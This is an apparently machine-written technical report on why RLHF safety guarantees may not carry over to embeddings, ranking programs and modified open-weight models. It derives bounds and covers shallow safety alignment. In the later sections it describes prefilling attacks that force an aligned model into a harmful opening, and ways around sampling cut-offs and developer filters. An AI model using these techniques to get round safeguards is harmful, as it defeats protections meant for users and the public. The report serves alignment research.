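# When RLHF alignment fails to carry over to embeddings, ranking and modified open weights

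## How RLHF works and how aligned models are reused

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to write answers that the second model scores highly. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call RLHF a default ingredient in many developers' training. The aim is a model that does what people ask and rarely produces abuse or dangerous instructions. People in the field call such a model aligned, which here means only that it behaves as its developer intends.

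Developers mostly check a language model's alignment by looking at what it writes, but models have other uses. Search engines compare a model's internal vectors, and ranking systems sort documents or job applicants by its probabilities. Many people also download published models, alter them and publish the results. Readers need to know a little about what happens inside a model to judge whether alignment carries over to these uses.

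### One prompt through the model

The example here uses the prompt "My new neighbour is an" and the model Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025. Newer generations have followed, but people still use it heavily. Qwen's page for the model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, showed 11.6 million downloads in one month in spring 2026.

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose this prompt becomes five tokens, one per word. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table. Each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. The five vectors then pass through 36 layers. (Both sizes come from the configuration file that Qwen published with the model.) Each layer computes a new vector for every token, mixing in information only from earlier tokens. The vector that a layer computes for a token is called a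 hidden state, so this prompt produces 5 × 36 = 180 hidden states.

Since information flows only forwards, the state at "an" is the only one in the last layer that can reflect the whole prompt. Call it $h$. The output layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix with one row $w_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, 151,936 rows in all, and turns the results into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_v \cdot h)}{\sum_u \exp(w_u \cdot h)}$$

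Here $x$ is the prompt, and the sum in the denominator runs over every token $u$ in the vocabulary. In an invented example, the model gives "artist" a probability of 0.21, "engineer" 0.17 and "idiot" 0.03. To write text, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

Sampling usually excludes most of the vocabulary. Qwen recommends choosing only among the 20 most probable tokens, so at every step the model also computes 151,916 probabilities for tokens that can't be chosen. If "idiot" drops to twenty-fifth place, it won't appear at that point in the answer, but a program can still read its probability.

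In this report, a "readout" is a way of taking a result from this computation, such as sampling text, reading the probability of a particular token, or extracting a hidden state.

### From base model to aligned model

Training begins with pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next at each position. The resulting base model has most of the capabilities of the finished assistant, and according to Dung and Mai, later alignment training mostly draws out and refines them. But a base model only continues text, so it may follow a request for advice with more requests for advice, as might happen on a web forum.

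RLHF starts from there. The recipe that OpenAI made familiar with its InstructGPT models in 2022 has three steps.

In the first step, people write demonstrations, which are good answers to sample prompts, and developers train the model to predict them token by token, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. The resulting model serves as the reference in the third step and is written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are answers.

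In the second step the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and raters choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. They fit it so that the difference between two rewards predicts the raters' choice:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

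The subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser". If the winner's reward is 2 higher than the loser's, the formula predicts that raters will prefer the winner 88% of the time.

The third step is the reinforcement learning itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to raise the score. Left alone, this process tends to drift towards strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, give the objective in its standard form, here with $y$ for the answer:

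$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over prompts, and the inner $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the answers that the model in training, $\pi$, would write to each prompt. $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes $y$ in reply to $x$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over those same answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The positive number $\lambda$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Li and colleagues assume that $r$ is the true reward. In practice developers have only the reward model's estimate. Dung and Mai point out that RLHF depends heavily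 on this estimate, which requires raters to recognise a good answer and the reward model to represent their preferences faithfully.

This objective contains only prompts, answers, scores for answers and probabilities of answers. Hidden states affect it only through those probabilities. Training therefore changes the hidden states, but the objective has the same value for any hidden states that produce the same probabilities.

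Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, in place of the second and third steps. The RLHF objective has an exact optimum, and at that optimum the difference in reward between two answers depends only on how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference's. DPO puts that expression into the raters' formula above and trains directly on pairs of answers:

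$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\lambda\, g_\theta(x,y_w) - \lambda\, g_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad g_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters being trained, $\pi_\theta$ is the model they define, and the average is over a dataset of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The quantity $g_\theta$ is the amount by which training has raised an answer's log-probability. The symbols $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ have the same meaning as before, but most papers on DPO write $\beta$ for $\lambda$. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $g_\theta$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss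 falls to about 0.626. The loss also falls if both answers become less probable, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. DPO, like RLHF, acts only on the probabilities of written answers.

### Three ways to reuse the result

An embedding is a single vector that represents a text. To make one, an engineer feeds the text to the model, skips the output layer and pools the hidden states, either by averaging them over all tokens or by keeping only the last token's. *PromptEmbedder* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the input is a short instruction that names the task, then the text, then an end marker whose hidden state becomes the embedding. A search system (a retriever) computes these vectors for all its documents in advance and, when a query arrives, returns the documents whose vectors are closest in direction to the query's. A language model without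 further training is not ideal for this because, as *ReverseEOL* (2026) notes, the last token's hidden state is suited more to predicting the next token than to summarising the preceding text. Builders therefore usually train the model further on pairs of related texts.

Alibaba's own embedding models are a current example. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, use the last layer's hidden state at the end marker as the embedding. For their largest model, this is a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same size as Qwen3-8B's hidden states. In June 2025 that model scored 70.58 on a broad multilingual benchmark, against 68.37 for Google's Gemini Embedding. Zhang and colleagues say they started from the "Qwen3 foundation models", but that family includes both base and instruction-tuned versions, so the phrase alone does not show whether the starting weights had any alignment training.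 Either way, an embedding model cannot refuse a request, because it returns a vector for any text.

The second reuse is ranking. A program can score a candidate text by its likelihood, adding up the log-probabilities that the model gives to its tokens one after another. It can use a reward model's score instead. Or it can put a question to the model about each candidate and read off the probability of a particular reply. Zhang and colleagues built their reranker, a model that reorders the documents a search has already found, in this last way. The prompt contains the query, a document and an instruction that defines relevance, and the score compares two possible next tokens:

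$$\text{score} = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

(They print the formula with exponentials, which is equivalent if their $P$ stands for a log-probability.) The formula ignores the other 151,934 tokens, which matters if someone applies it to an ordinary chat model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would decline to answer a question and puts 0.97 of its probability on the opening word of a refusal, 0.02 on "yes" and 0.01 on "no". Its text output would almost always be a refusal, but the ranking program would get a score of 0.67 and rank the candidate by it. Zhang and colleagues trained their reranker on "yes" and "no" labels, so it should seldom put much probability on anything else, but an off-the-shelf chat model that a recruiter's script uses to rank CVs has not had that training.

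The third reuse begins when a developer publishes a model's weights, or parameters, so that anyone with a suitable computer can run and change them. Some people fine-tune the whole model on new data. More people train an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside the original ones. Others merge models by averaging their parameters, or compress a model by quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. For example, hipfire, an engine for running models on AMD graphics cards, offers a 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B. The model's 8.2 billion parameters take up about 4.3 gigabytes at hipfire's figure of 0.53 bytes per parameter, compared with 16.4 gigabytes in the original 16-bit format. The same page listed 1,966 fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B in August 2026.

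That is only one model of one size. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of the whole Qwen family in a report of August 2026, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Constellation Research quotes the same report as finding roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026). Much of the gap probably comes from how derivatives are defined. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 for the family, or more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

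*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter count, which includes only derivatives with more than five downloads and a recorded parent among the language models it tracks. It excludes copies merely repackaged for home computers. By this count, Qwen models were the parents of 69% of new derivatives in February 2026.

*hf derivatives monthly* (2026), a dataset on Hugging Face, breaks the totals down by kind of change. These are its figures as of June 2026:

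| Developer of the original | All derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 |
| Meta | 38,818 | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 |
| DeepSeek | 7,439 | 2,100 | 3,131 | 1,748 |

(The row for Meta leaves out another 14,116 derivatives of models under its Facebook account.)

The number of derivatives is a poor measure of use, since many of them have hardly any users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) measured downloads across all kinds of model on Hugging Face. Fine-tuned models received 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining 16% and quantised models 4%. More relevant to alignment, 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traced the family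 trees of 1.86 million models, found that model descriptions become shorter and rely more on templates and automatic text as models get further from the original. Someone who downloads a model two rounds removed from an aligned one may find safety results only for the original.

### The question stated precisely

Suppose a developer reports that its model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than one prompt in a thousand. Behind that number stand a readout $R$ (sampled text, at certain settings), a range of inputs $D$ (the test prompts) and a set of weights $\theta$ (the released ones). The claim, a behavioural guarantee, has the form

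$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,R(\theta, x) \text{ is bad}\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the stated rate, here 0.001.

A downstream party changes at least one of the weights $\theta$, the inputs and the way the output is read. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight chat model changes $\theta$ and may keep everything else. The recruiter's script keeps the weights but reads a probability instead of text, and its inputs are CVs instead of the developer's test questions. An embedding system usually changes all three, because its builders train the weights further, run the model on web pages and search queries, and take a vector as output instead of text.

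The definition of "bad" may also need to change. Nobody can look at a vector of 4,096 numbers and tell whether it is abusive, so a bad outcome for a search system has to be defined as something like "an abusive passage comes first in the results", which the developer's test never measured. The question is what, if anything, a bound for one combination of readout, inputs and weights implies about another.

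## What RLHF promises and on what conditions

A guarantee can carry over to new uses only if it holds in the developer's own setting. The RLHF objective has an exact best solution, from which one can calculate how often a perfectly trained model would still give a harmful answer in that setting, and then how much that rate could grow when someone changes the inputs or the weights.

### The best policy under the objective

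For a single prompt $x$, both parts of the objective are averages over the answers that the model in training would write, so they combine into one:

$$J_x(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Now take each answer's probability under the reference model, multiply it by $\exp(r/\lambda)$, and divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

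$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

Solving this for $r$ and putting the result into the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J_x(\pi) = \lambda \log Z(x) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Training can change only the KL term. That term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, gives this derivation, but the formula is older. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces it through statistical physics, control theory and reinforcement learning, and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. The formula doesn't depend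 on where the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that it also holds when an automatic correctness check replaces human preferences.

Suppose the reference model has two possible replies to a dangerous request, a harmful answer with probability 0.2 and a refusal with probability 0.8. The harmful answer has reward 0, the refusal has reward 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The harmful answer gets a weight of $0.2 \times e^0 = 0.2$, and the refusal gets $0.8 \times e^5 \approx 118.7$. Dividing by the total gives the harmful answer a probability of about 0.0017, so perfect training reduces it from one reply in five to about one in 600.

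### Why the harmful answer never reaches zero

A language model computes its probabilities with an exponential, so every answer starts with a positive probability. Multiplying that probability by the exponential of a finite number keeps it positive. A bigger gap between the rewards quickly makes the harmful answer less likely. If the refusal's reward were 2.5 instead of 1, the harmful answer's probability would fall below one in a million, but reducing it to exactly zero would require an infinitely negative reward.

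Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. To ban cursing completely, they replace the exponential with a factor of 0 for any text that contains a curse and 1 for every other text.

Developers can also reduce the probability of a bad answer to zero in the text that users see, without changing the model. Sampling from only the 20 most probable tokens makes some answers impossible, and a filter can throw away a bad answer and ask for another. Both are applied after the model has computed its probabilities, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the developer's filter, and a program that reads the probabilities bypasses the sampling cut-off. The remaining probability also matters to attackers. *Fundamental Limitations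 of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its own formal framework, that for any behaviour that keeps a positive probability, there is a prompt that can bring it out.

### Wrong rewards and imperfect training

The 0.17% figure is right only if the rewards are, because any error in the reward model's estimate also enters the exponent. The table repeats the example with different values of $\lambda$ and different scores for the harmful answer. The refusal's score is always 1, and the correct score for the harmful answer is 0.

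| $\lambda$ | Harmful answer scored 0 | Scored 0.5 | Scored 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 8.4% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0.17% | 2.0% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.17% | 65% |

If the reward model's error still leaves the refusal with the higher score, training makes the harmful answer less common, but not by as much as it should. In the last column the reward model slightly prefers the harmful answer, and training raises that answer's probability above the initial 20%. A weaker penalty then raises it further. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as $\lambda$ approaches zero, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the reference supports, and here that would be the harmful one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar two-answer example, in which RLHF lowers the true rate of acceptable answers even though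 the reward looked predictive during training.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the true reward lost by training on an estimate of it depends on $\exp(\text{error}/\lambda)$, so a given error matters far more when the penalty weight $\lambda$ is small.

Real training also falls short of $\pi^*$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple calculated the most reward that any method could gain for a given KL divergence from the starting model. They compared the common reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and GRPO with this limit on a summarisation task and a safety task, using models of one and seven billion parameters. Even after an extensive search for good settings, both algorithms stayed well below the limit at every divergence tested. Drawing many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward came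 close to the limit. The 0.17% figure therefore describes an ideal, and a real model trained with the same rewards and penalty could do worse.

### From training prompts to new ones

The formula gives the best policy for each prompt in training, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on $n$ prompts also does well on others. Li and colleagues address that question in their generalisation theory.

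They represent each prompt-answer pair as a list of numbers, its features, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these. They also assume that the features are bounded and that training uses the true reward. Their main assumption, "feature coverage", concerns the directions in which features vary among answers to the training prompts. The features of any other prompt-answer pair must be a combination of those directions, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$.

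Suppose one feature records whether an answer favours applicants from a particular university. If answers to the training prompts never differ on this feature, training provides no information about its weight. Coverage then fails for a prompt about CVs where answers do differ on it.

Under these assumptions, Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy's objective $J$ falls short of the best policy's by at most order $n^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as many prompts would roughly halve the bound. The bound doesn't grow directly with the number of features, but its constant can be large if the training answers barely vary in some direction.

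The result also covers training by small steps, but for an algorithm that uses one prompt per step, the guarantee reaches the same order only after $n^4$ steps, which is $10^{16}$ for $n = 10{,}000$ prompts. They checked the predicted rates in simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions, without training a language model.

Li and colleagues warn that real preferences may not fit a linear reward, and that people who apply the bounds in safety-critical settings without allowing for this could underestimate alignment errors. They add that stable training will carry biases from the training data into the finished model. The theorem also concerns average reward over prompts from the same source as the training prompts, but a recruiter or a search company needs to know about failures on prompts from other sources.

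### The same model on new inputs

Suppose a developer has measured a failure rate $\varepsilon$ on test prompts drawn from a distribution $D$, and a downstream party will use the same model, read in the same way, on prompts from $D'$. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that the model's output for prompt $x$ is bad. If no prompt is more than $C$ times as likely under $D'$ as under $D$, then

$$\Pr_{D'}[\text{bad}] = \sum_x D'(x)\,b(x) \;\le\; C\sum_x D(x)\,b(x) = C\varepsilon$$

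With a tested rate of 0.1% and $C = 50$, the new rate is at most 5%.

That worst case can happen. If 2% of the test prompts concern medication and a pharmacy uses the model only for such questions, each of those prompts becomes 50 times as likely. If all the failures in the test came from medication prompts, the pharmacy will see a failure rate of 5%. If they were spread evenly over topics, it will still see 0.1%. The overall test result is the same in both cases, but a breakdown by topic could distinguish them.

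To be sure from the overall result alone that the failure rate at the pharmacy is at most 0.1%, the developer would need to show an overall failure rate of at most 0.002%. Doing so with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 independent test prompts without a failure, compared with about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

In practice, $C$ is hard to find. Nobody knows the probability of a particular CV under a developer's test distribution, and for most long documents it is effectively zero. One can instead sort prompts into categories and compare the categories' shares, as in the pharmacy example, but this assumes that prompts within a category are alike in both settings. If a share $\eta$ of the new prompts lies outside anything tested, the bound becomes $C\varepsilon + \eta$, because all of those prompts could fail. An attacker who chooses the prompts can make $\eta$ equal to one, which leaves no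 guarantee.

### Changed weights on the same inputs

Suppose someone modifies the weights but keeps the prompts and still reads written answers. Let $Q$ be the original model's distribution over whole responses to a prompt and $P$ the modified model's, with $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) \le \delta$. For any set of responses, such as all the harmful ones, let $p$ and $q$ be its probabilities under $P$ and $Q$.

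Sorting responses into harmful and harmless throws away the differences within each group, and this can only reduce the KL divergence. Therefore

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; \delta$$

The left side is at least $2(p-q)^2$. Both expressions are zero when $q = p$, and the derivative of their difference with respect to $q$ is

$$(q-p)\left(\frac{1}{q(1-q)} - 4\right)$$

Since $q(1-q)$ is never more than 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore falls as $q$ approaches $p$ from below and rises afterwards, so it never drops below zero. This gives a bound known as Pinsker's inequality:

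$$|p-q| \le \sqrt{\delta/2}$$

If the KL divergence between the modified model and the original is at most 0.02 (using natural logarithms), the probability of any set of responses changes by at most 0.1.

This bound is weak for rare failures, since a rate of 0.1% could rise to 10.1%. With $q = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.02$, the inequality before the simplification limits $p$ to about 1.2%. For comparison, in the two-answer example, going from the best policy back to its reference model takes about 0.78 nats, so a modification of that size can undo all of the alignment training.

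This bound requires the divergence over whole responses, which adds up token by token. An average of 0.001 nats per token comes to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens, and Pinsker's inequality then allows a probability to change by as much as 0.5. The average also has to be taken over text that the modified model writes, rather than a fixed collection of articles.

The same mathematics shows that a small shortfall in $J$ can allow a large relative increase in a rare harm. The derivation of the best policy implies that the shortfall equals $\lambda$ times the average KL divergence from that policy. In the two-answer example, a shortfall of only 0.01 permits a divergence of 0.05 nats, which could raise the harmful answer's probability from 0.17% to 2.7%. A bound on average reward, like Li and colleagues', therefore has to be very tight to constrain rare harms much.

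Changing both the inputs and the weights compounds the problem. A modification within 0.02 nats allows 1.2% on the test prompts, and inputs with $C = 50$ then allow about 62%.

### A different readout

No comparable bound covers a change of readout. The chat model in the earlier ranking example would almost always refuse, yet its probabilities of 0.02 for "yes" and 0.01 for "no" gave a score of 0.67. If a modification swaps those two probabilities, the score drops to 0.33. The KL divergence between the two versions is only 0.007 nats, and a person reading the replies would notice a difference in about one in a hundred. A small KL divergence doesn't limit changes in hidden states either, as a later section explains.

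Some programs that look like a new readout are safe in this respect. If a recruiter's script has the model write a rating and then extracts the number from the text, a bad rating is still a set of written responses, so both bounds apply to it. But the developer must have measured how often bad ratings occur, and a test of dangerous requests doesn't measure that.

### Which premises each reuse breaks

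A developer's guarantee therefore carries over directly under three premises: the same readout, inputs that the test covered, and the same weights.

| Reuse | Same readout | Covered inputs | Same weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings for search | Broken: a vector replaces text | Usually broken: web pages and queries replace chat prompts | Usually broken: builders train the model further |
| Ranking by likelihood, reply probability or reward | Broken, unless the program reads a written answer | Usually broken: documents or CVs replace test questions | Holds for an unmodified chat model; broken for a trained reranker or a separate reward model |
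| Modified open weights, still used for chat | Holds if the sampling settings and filters stay the same | Depends on the new users | Broken, though a measured KL divergence can limit the damage |

When a premise no longer holds, the reason to expect a low failure rate is gone, but that isn't evidence that the rate is high. For example, fine-tuning a chat model on recipes changes its weights, but the new model may refuse dangerous requests as often as the original did. Finding out requires repeating the safety test on the new model.

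## What alignment training changes inside the model

Embeddings and many ranking programs use a model's internal computation, not the text it generates, so how alignment training affects them depends on which parts of that computation it changes. Most research on this question covers only one behaviour, refusing dangerous requests.

### The first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They used a jailbroken copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. They ran both versions of each model over these answers and calculated the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities at every token. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, so once a harmful answer has begun, the aligned model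 continues it much as the base model would.

Changing how a reply begins is enough to make a model look safe, because refusals usually begin with the same few phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues forced the base models to begin with various refusal phrases and then let them continue. The table shows the share of harmful replies.

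| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When Qi and colleagues forced aligned models to begin with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as the forced opening got longer. Forcing the opening in this way is known as a prefilling attack, and they call the weakness it exploits shallow safety alignment.

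Researchers have suggested two reasons why alignment training may not teach a model to recover from a harmful opening. First, people who write demonstrations don't write answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, so the model has no such examples to learn from. Second, reinforcement learning applies the reward only to answers that the model itself writes. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training on what to do after one.

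The finding matters for a program that ranks texts by likelihood, because the aligned model would give most tokens in a long harmful text log-probabilities close to the base model's.

### Expected harm as a running forecast

Young (2026) argues in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard RLHF objective, so better optimisation or more data would not remove it. For a fixed prompt, $P_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model gives the complete answer $y$, and each answer has a harm score between 0 and 1. The objective uses minus the harm score as the reward and the base model as the reference.

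Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. Before token $t$ is drawn, the average of $h_t$ over the possible tokens equals $h_{t-1}$, because $h_{t-1}$ already includes any predictable change. This property makes the sequence a martingale. The updates $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ are therefore uncorrelated, so their average squares, $I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$, add up to the total variance of harm. Young calls $I_t$ the harm information at position $t$.

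Now consider how the expected harm responds to a small change in the parameters. The standard policy-gradient formula multiplies each answer's harm by $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y)$, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that answer more likely. Both factors split into one term per position. Most of the cross terms vanish: forecast updates before position $t$ are already settled when token $t$ is drawn, and later updates average to zero whichever token comes up. That leaves

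$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Each position contributes the covariance, over possible next tokens, between the expected harm after each token and the direction that makes that token more likely. If every possible token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero.

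Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ tokens determine the harm score. After position $k$ the forecast can't change, so its covariance with anything is zero and later positions contribute nothing to the harm gradient. Where harm is mostly but not fully settled, the contribution is small because it is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$.

### A three-token example

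Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's house, and every answer has three words. The first is "Sure" or "Sorry", with probability 0.5 each. Anything after "Sorry" is harmless. After "Sure", the second word is "use" with probability 0.8, which leads to harmful advice, or "ask" with probability 0.2, which leads to "ask them". The third word only completes the phrase, so "use wire" and "use tools" are equally harmful.

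The expected harm starts at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. It rises to 0.8 if the first word is "Sure" and falls to 0 if it is "Sorry". The second word fixes it at 1 or 0, so the harm horizon is two words.

We can give each choice its own parameter: the log-odds of "Sure", of "use" after "Sure", and of "wire" after "use". For the first, $\nabla\log P$ is +0.5 when the model picks "Sure" and −0.5 when it picks "Sorry", so the covariance is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. For the second, the covariance is 0.8 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.16 when the model reaches that choice, which happens half the time, so the overall covariance is 0.08. For the third, the covariance is zero.

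The formula for the best policy leads to the same place without any gradients. Split into tokens, it becomes

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}$$

where $V$ is the average of $\exp(r/\lambda)$ over the ways the reference model might finish the answer. Beyond the horizon the reward is settled, so the two $V$s are equal and the best policy has exactly the reference model's probabilities.

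With $\lambda = 0.2$, the probability of "Sure" falls from 50% to 17%, and that of "use" after "Sure" falls from 80% to 2.6%. Harmful answers fall from 40% to 0.45% of the total. The relative probabilities of "wire" and "tools" don't change, so an attacker who supplies "Sure, use" gets the same ending as before training.

| Word | Harm information $I_t$ | Contribution to the gradient | KL divergence at the best policy, in nats |
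|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Young also proves that for light training, where $\lambda$ is large, the KL divergence at each position tracks its harm information. The first word would then have twice the divergence of the second. The last column shows that this result does not extend to $\lambda = 0.2$, where the two divergences are about equal.

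### What the proof leaves open

Young's paper has no experiments, so it doesn't measure $I_t$ in a real model. Its premise that early tokens usually decide harm comes from refusals. But an answer that opens politely and gives the dangerous detail in its last paragraph has a horizon near its end.

The proof also differs from Qi and colleagues' explanation, although both predict shallow alignment. Suppose training has already cut the probability of "Sure" in the example to 1%. The second word's contribution to the gradient falls from 0.08 to 0.0016, even though that word still decides whether the answer is harmful. Training on the second word has almost stopped because the model rarely reaches it. This is Qi and colleagues' explanation, and it doesn't depend on the harm horizon.

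Young extends the conclusion to DPO, but the gradient formula averages over answers that the model samples. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, and its loss includes the log-probability of every token in the rejected answer, so it acts directly on late tokens too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of a rejected answer. At positions 20 to 100, mean suppression across three models was 3.3 for standard DPO and reached 9.0 for the paper's own method, Staged-Competence. Neither figure is what one would expect if late positions kept the base model's probabilities.

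Young assumes that harm depends only on the output text. This assumption fits RLHF, where the reward model takes only that text as input, but Young acknowledges that it excludes methods that train hidden states directly.

The hardest problem for the result about KL divergence is that a real network shares its parameters across positions. The result assumes that each position has its own parameters, whereas Qwen3-8B uses the same 36 layers at every token. A change that makes "Sorry" more likely at the start of an answer therefore also alters the computation at the two-hundredth token. In an appendix, Young concedes that probabilities late in the answer can change, but proves that the change is uncorrelated with expected harm. Young therefore predicts that, after a harmful opening, an aligned model is about as likely as its base model to turn back to a refusal.

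That prediction doesn't follow from the proof. Expected harm is constant beyond the horizon, so it is uncorrelated with every possible change, including one that makes the model break off and apologise half the time. Experiments are needed to determine whether refusals spread to later positions through shared weights. By the formula above, a flexible enough network trained to the exact optimum would still be shallowly aligned, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that real training stops well short of that optimum.

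The hidden states at a position can also change even when that position's contribution is zero. The gradient from the first answer token passes back through the hidden states of the whole prompt, because the model computes that token's probability from them. Training therefore changes how the model processes prompts. An embedding system feeds the model documents in place of a prompt, so results about late answer tokens don't show whether the system's vectors have changed.

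Young proposes penalizing the model when it gives a low probability to recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", after harmful openings that don't come from its own answers. Beyond the horizon, this adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery. If the base model would recover 1% of the time, adding 5 to the log-odds raises that to 60%. Qi and colleagues had already used a similar method, training models on answers that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal. This increased the divergence from the base model at later tokens and often made models more robust to prefilling. Since the same architecture can do better, the usual training data and objective seem to cause much of the shallowness.

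### A second explanation, from confident continuation

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the same pattern by the base model's existing tendency to continue an answer in the way it began, which they call autoregressive consistency. After "I cannot fulfil your", for example, the next word is easy to guess, and a model learns little from a token it already predicts. Formally, they assume that after some position $t_c$, the base model gives the next token of every training answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$.

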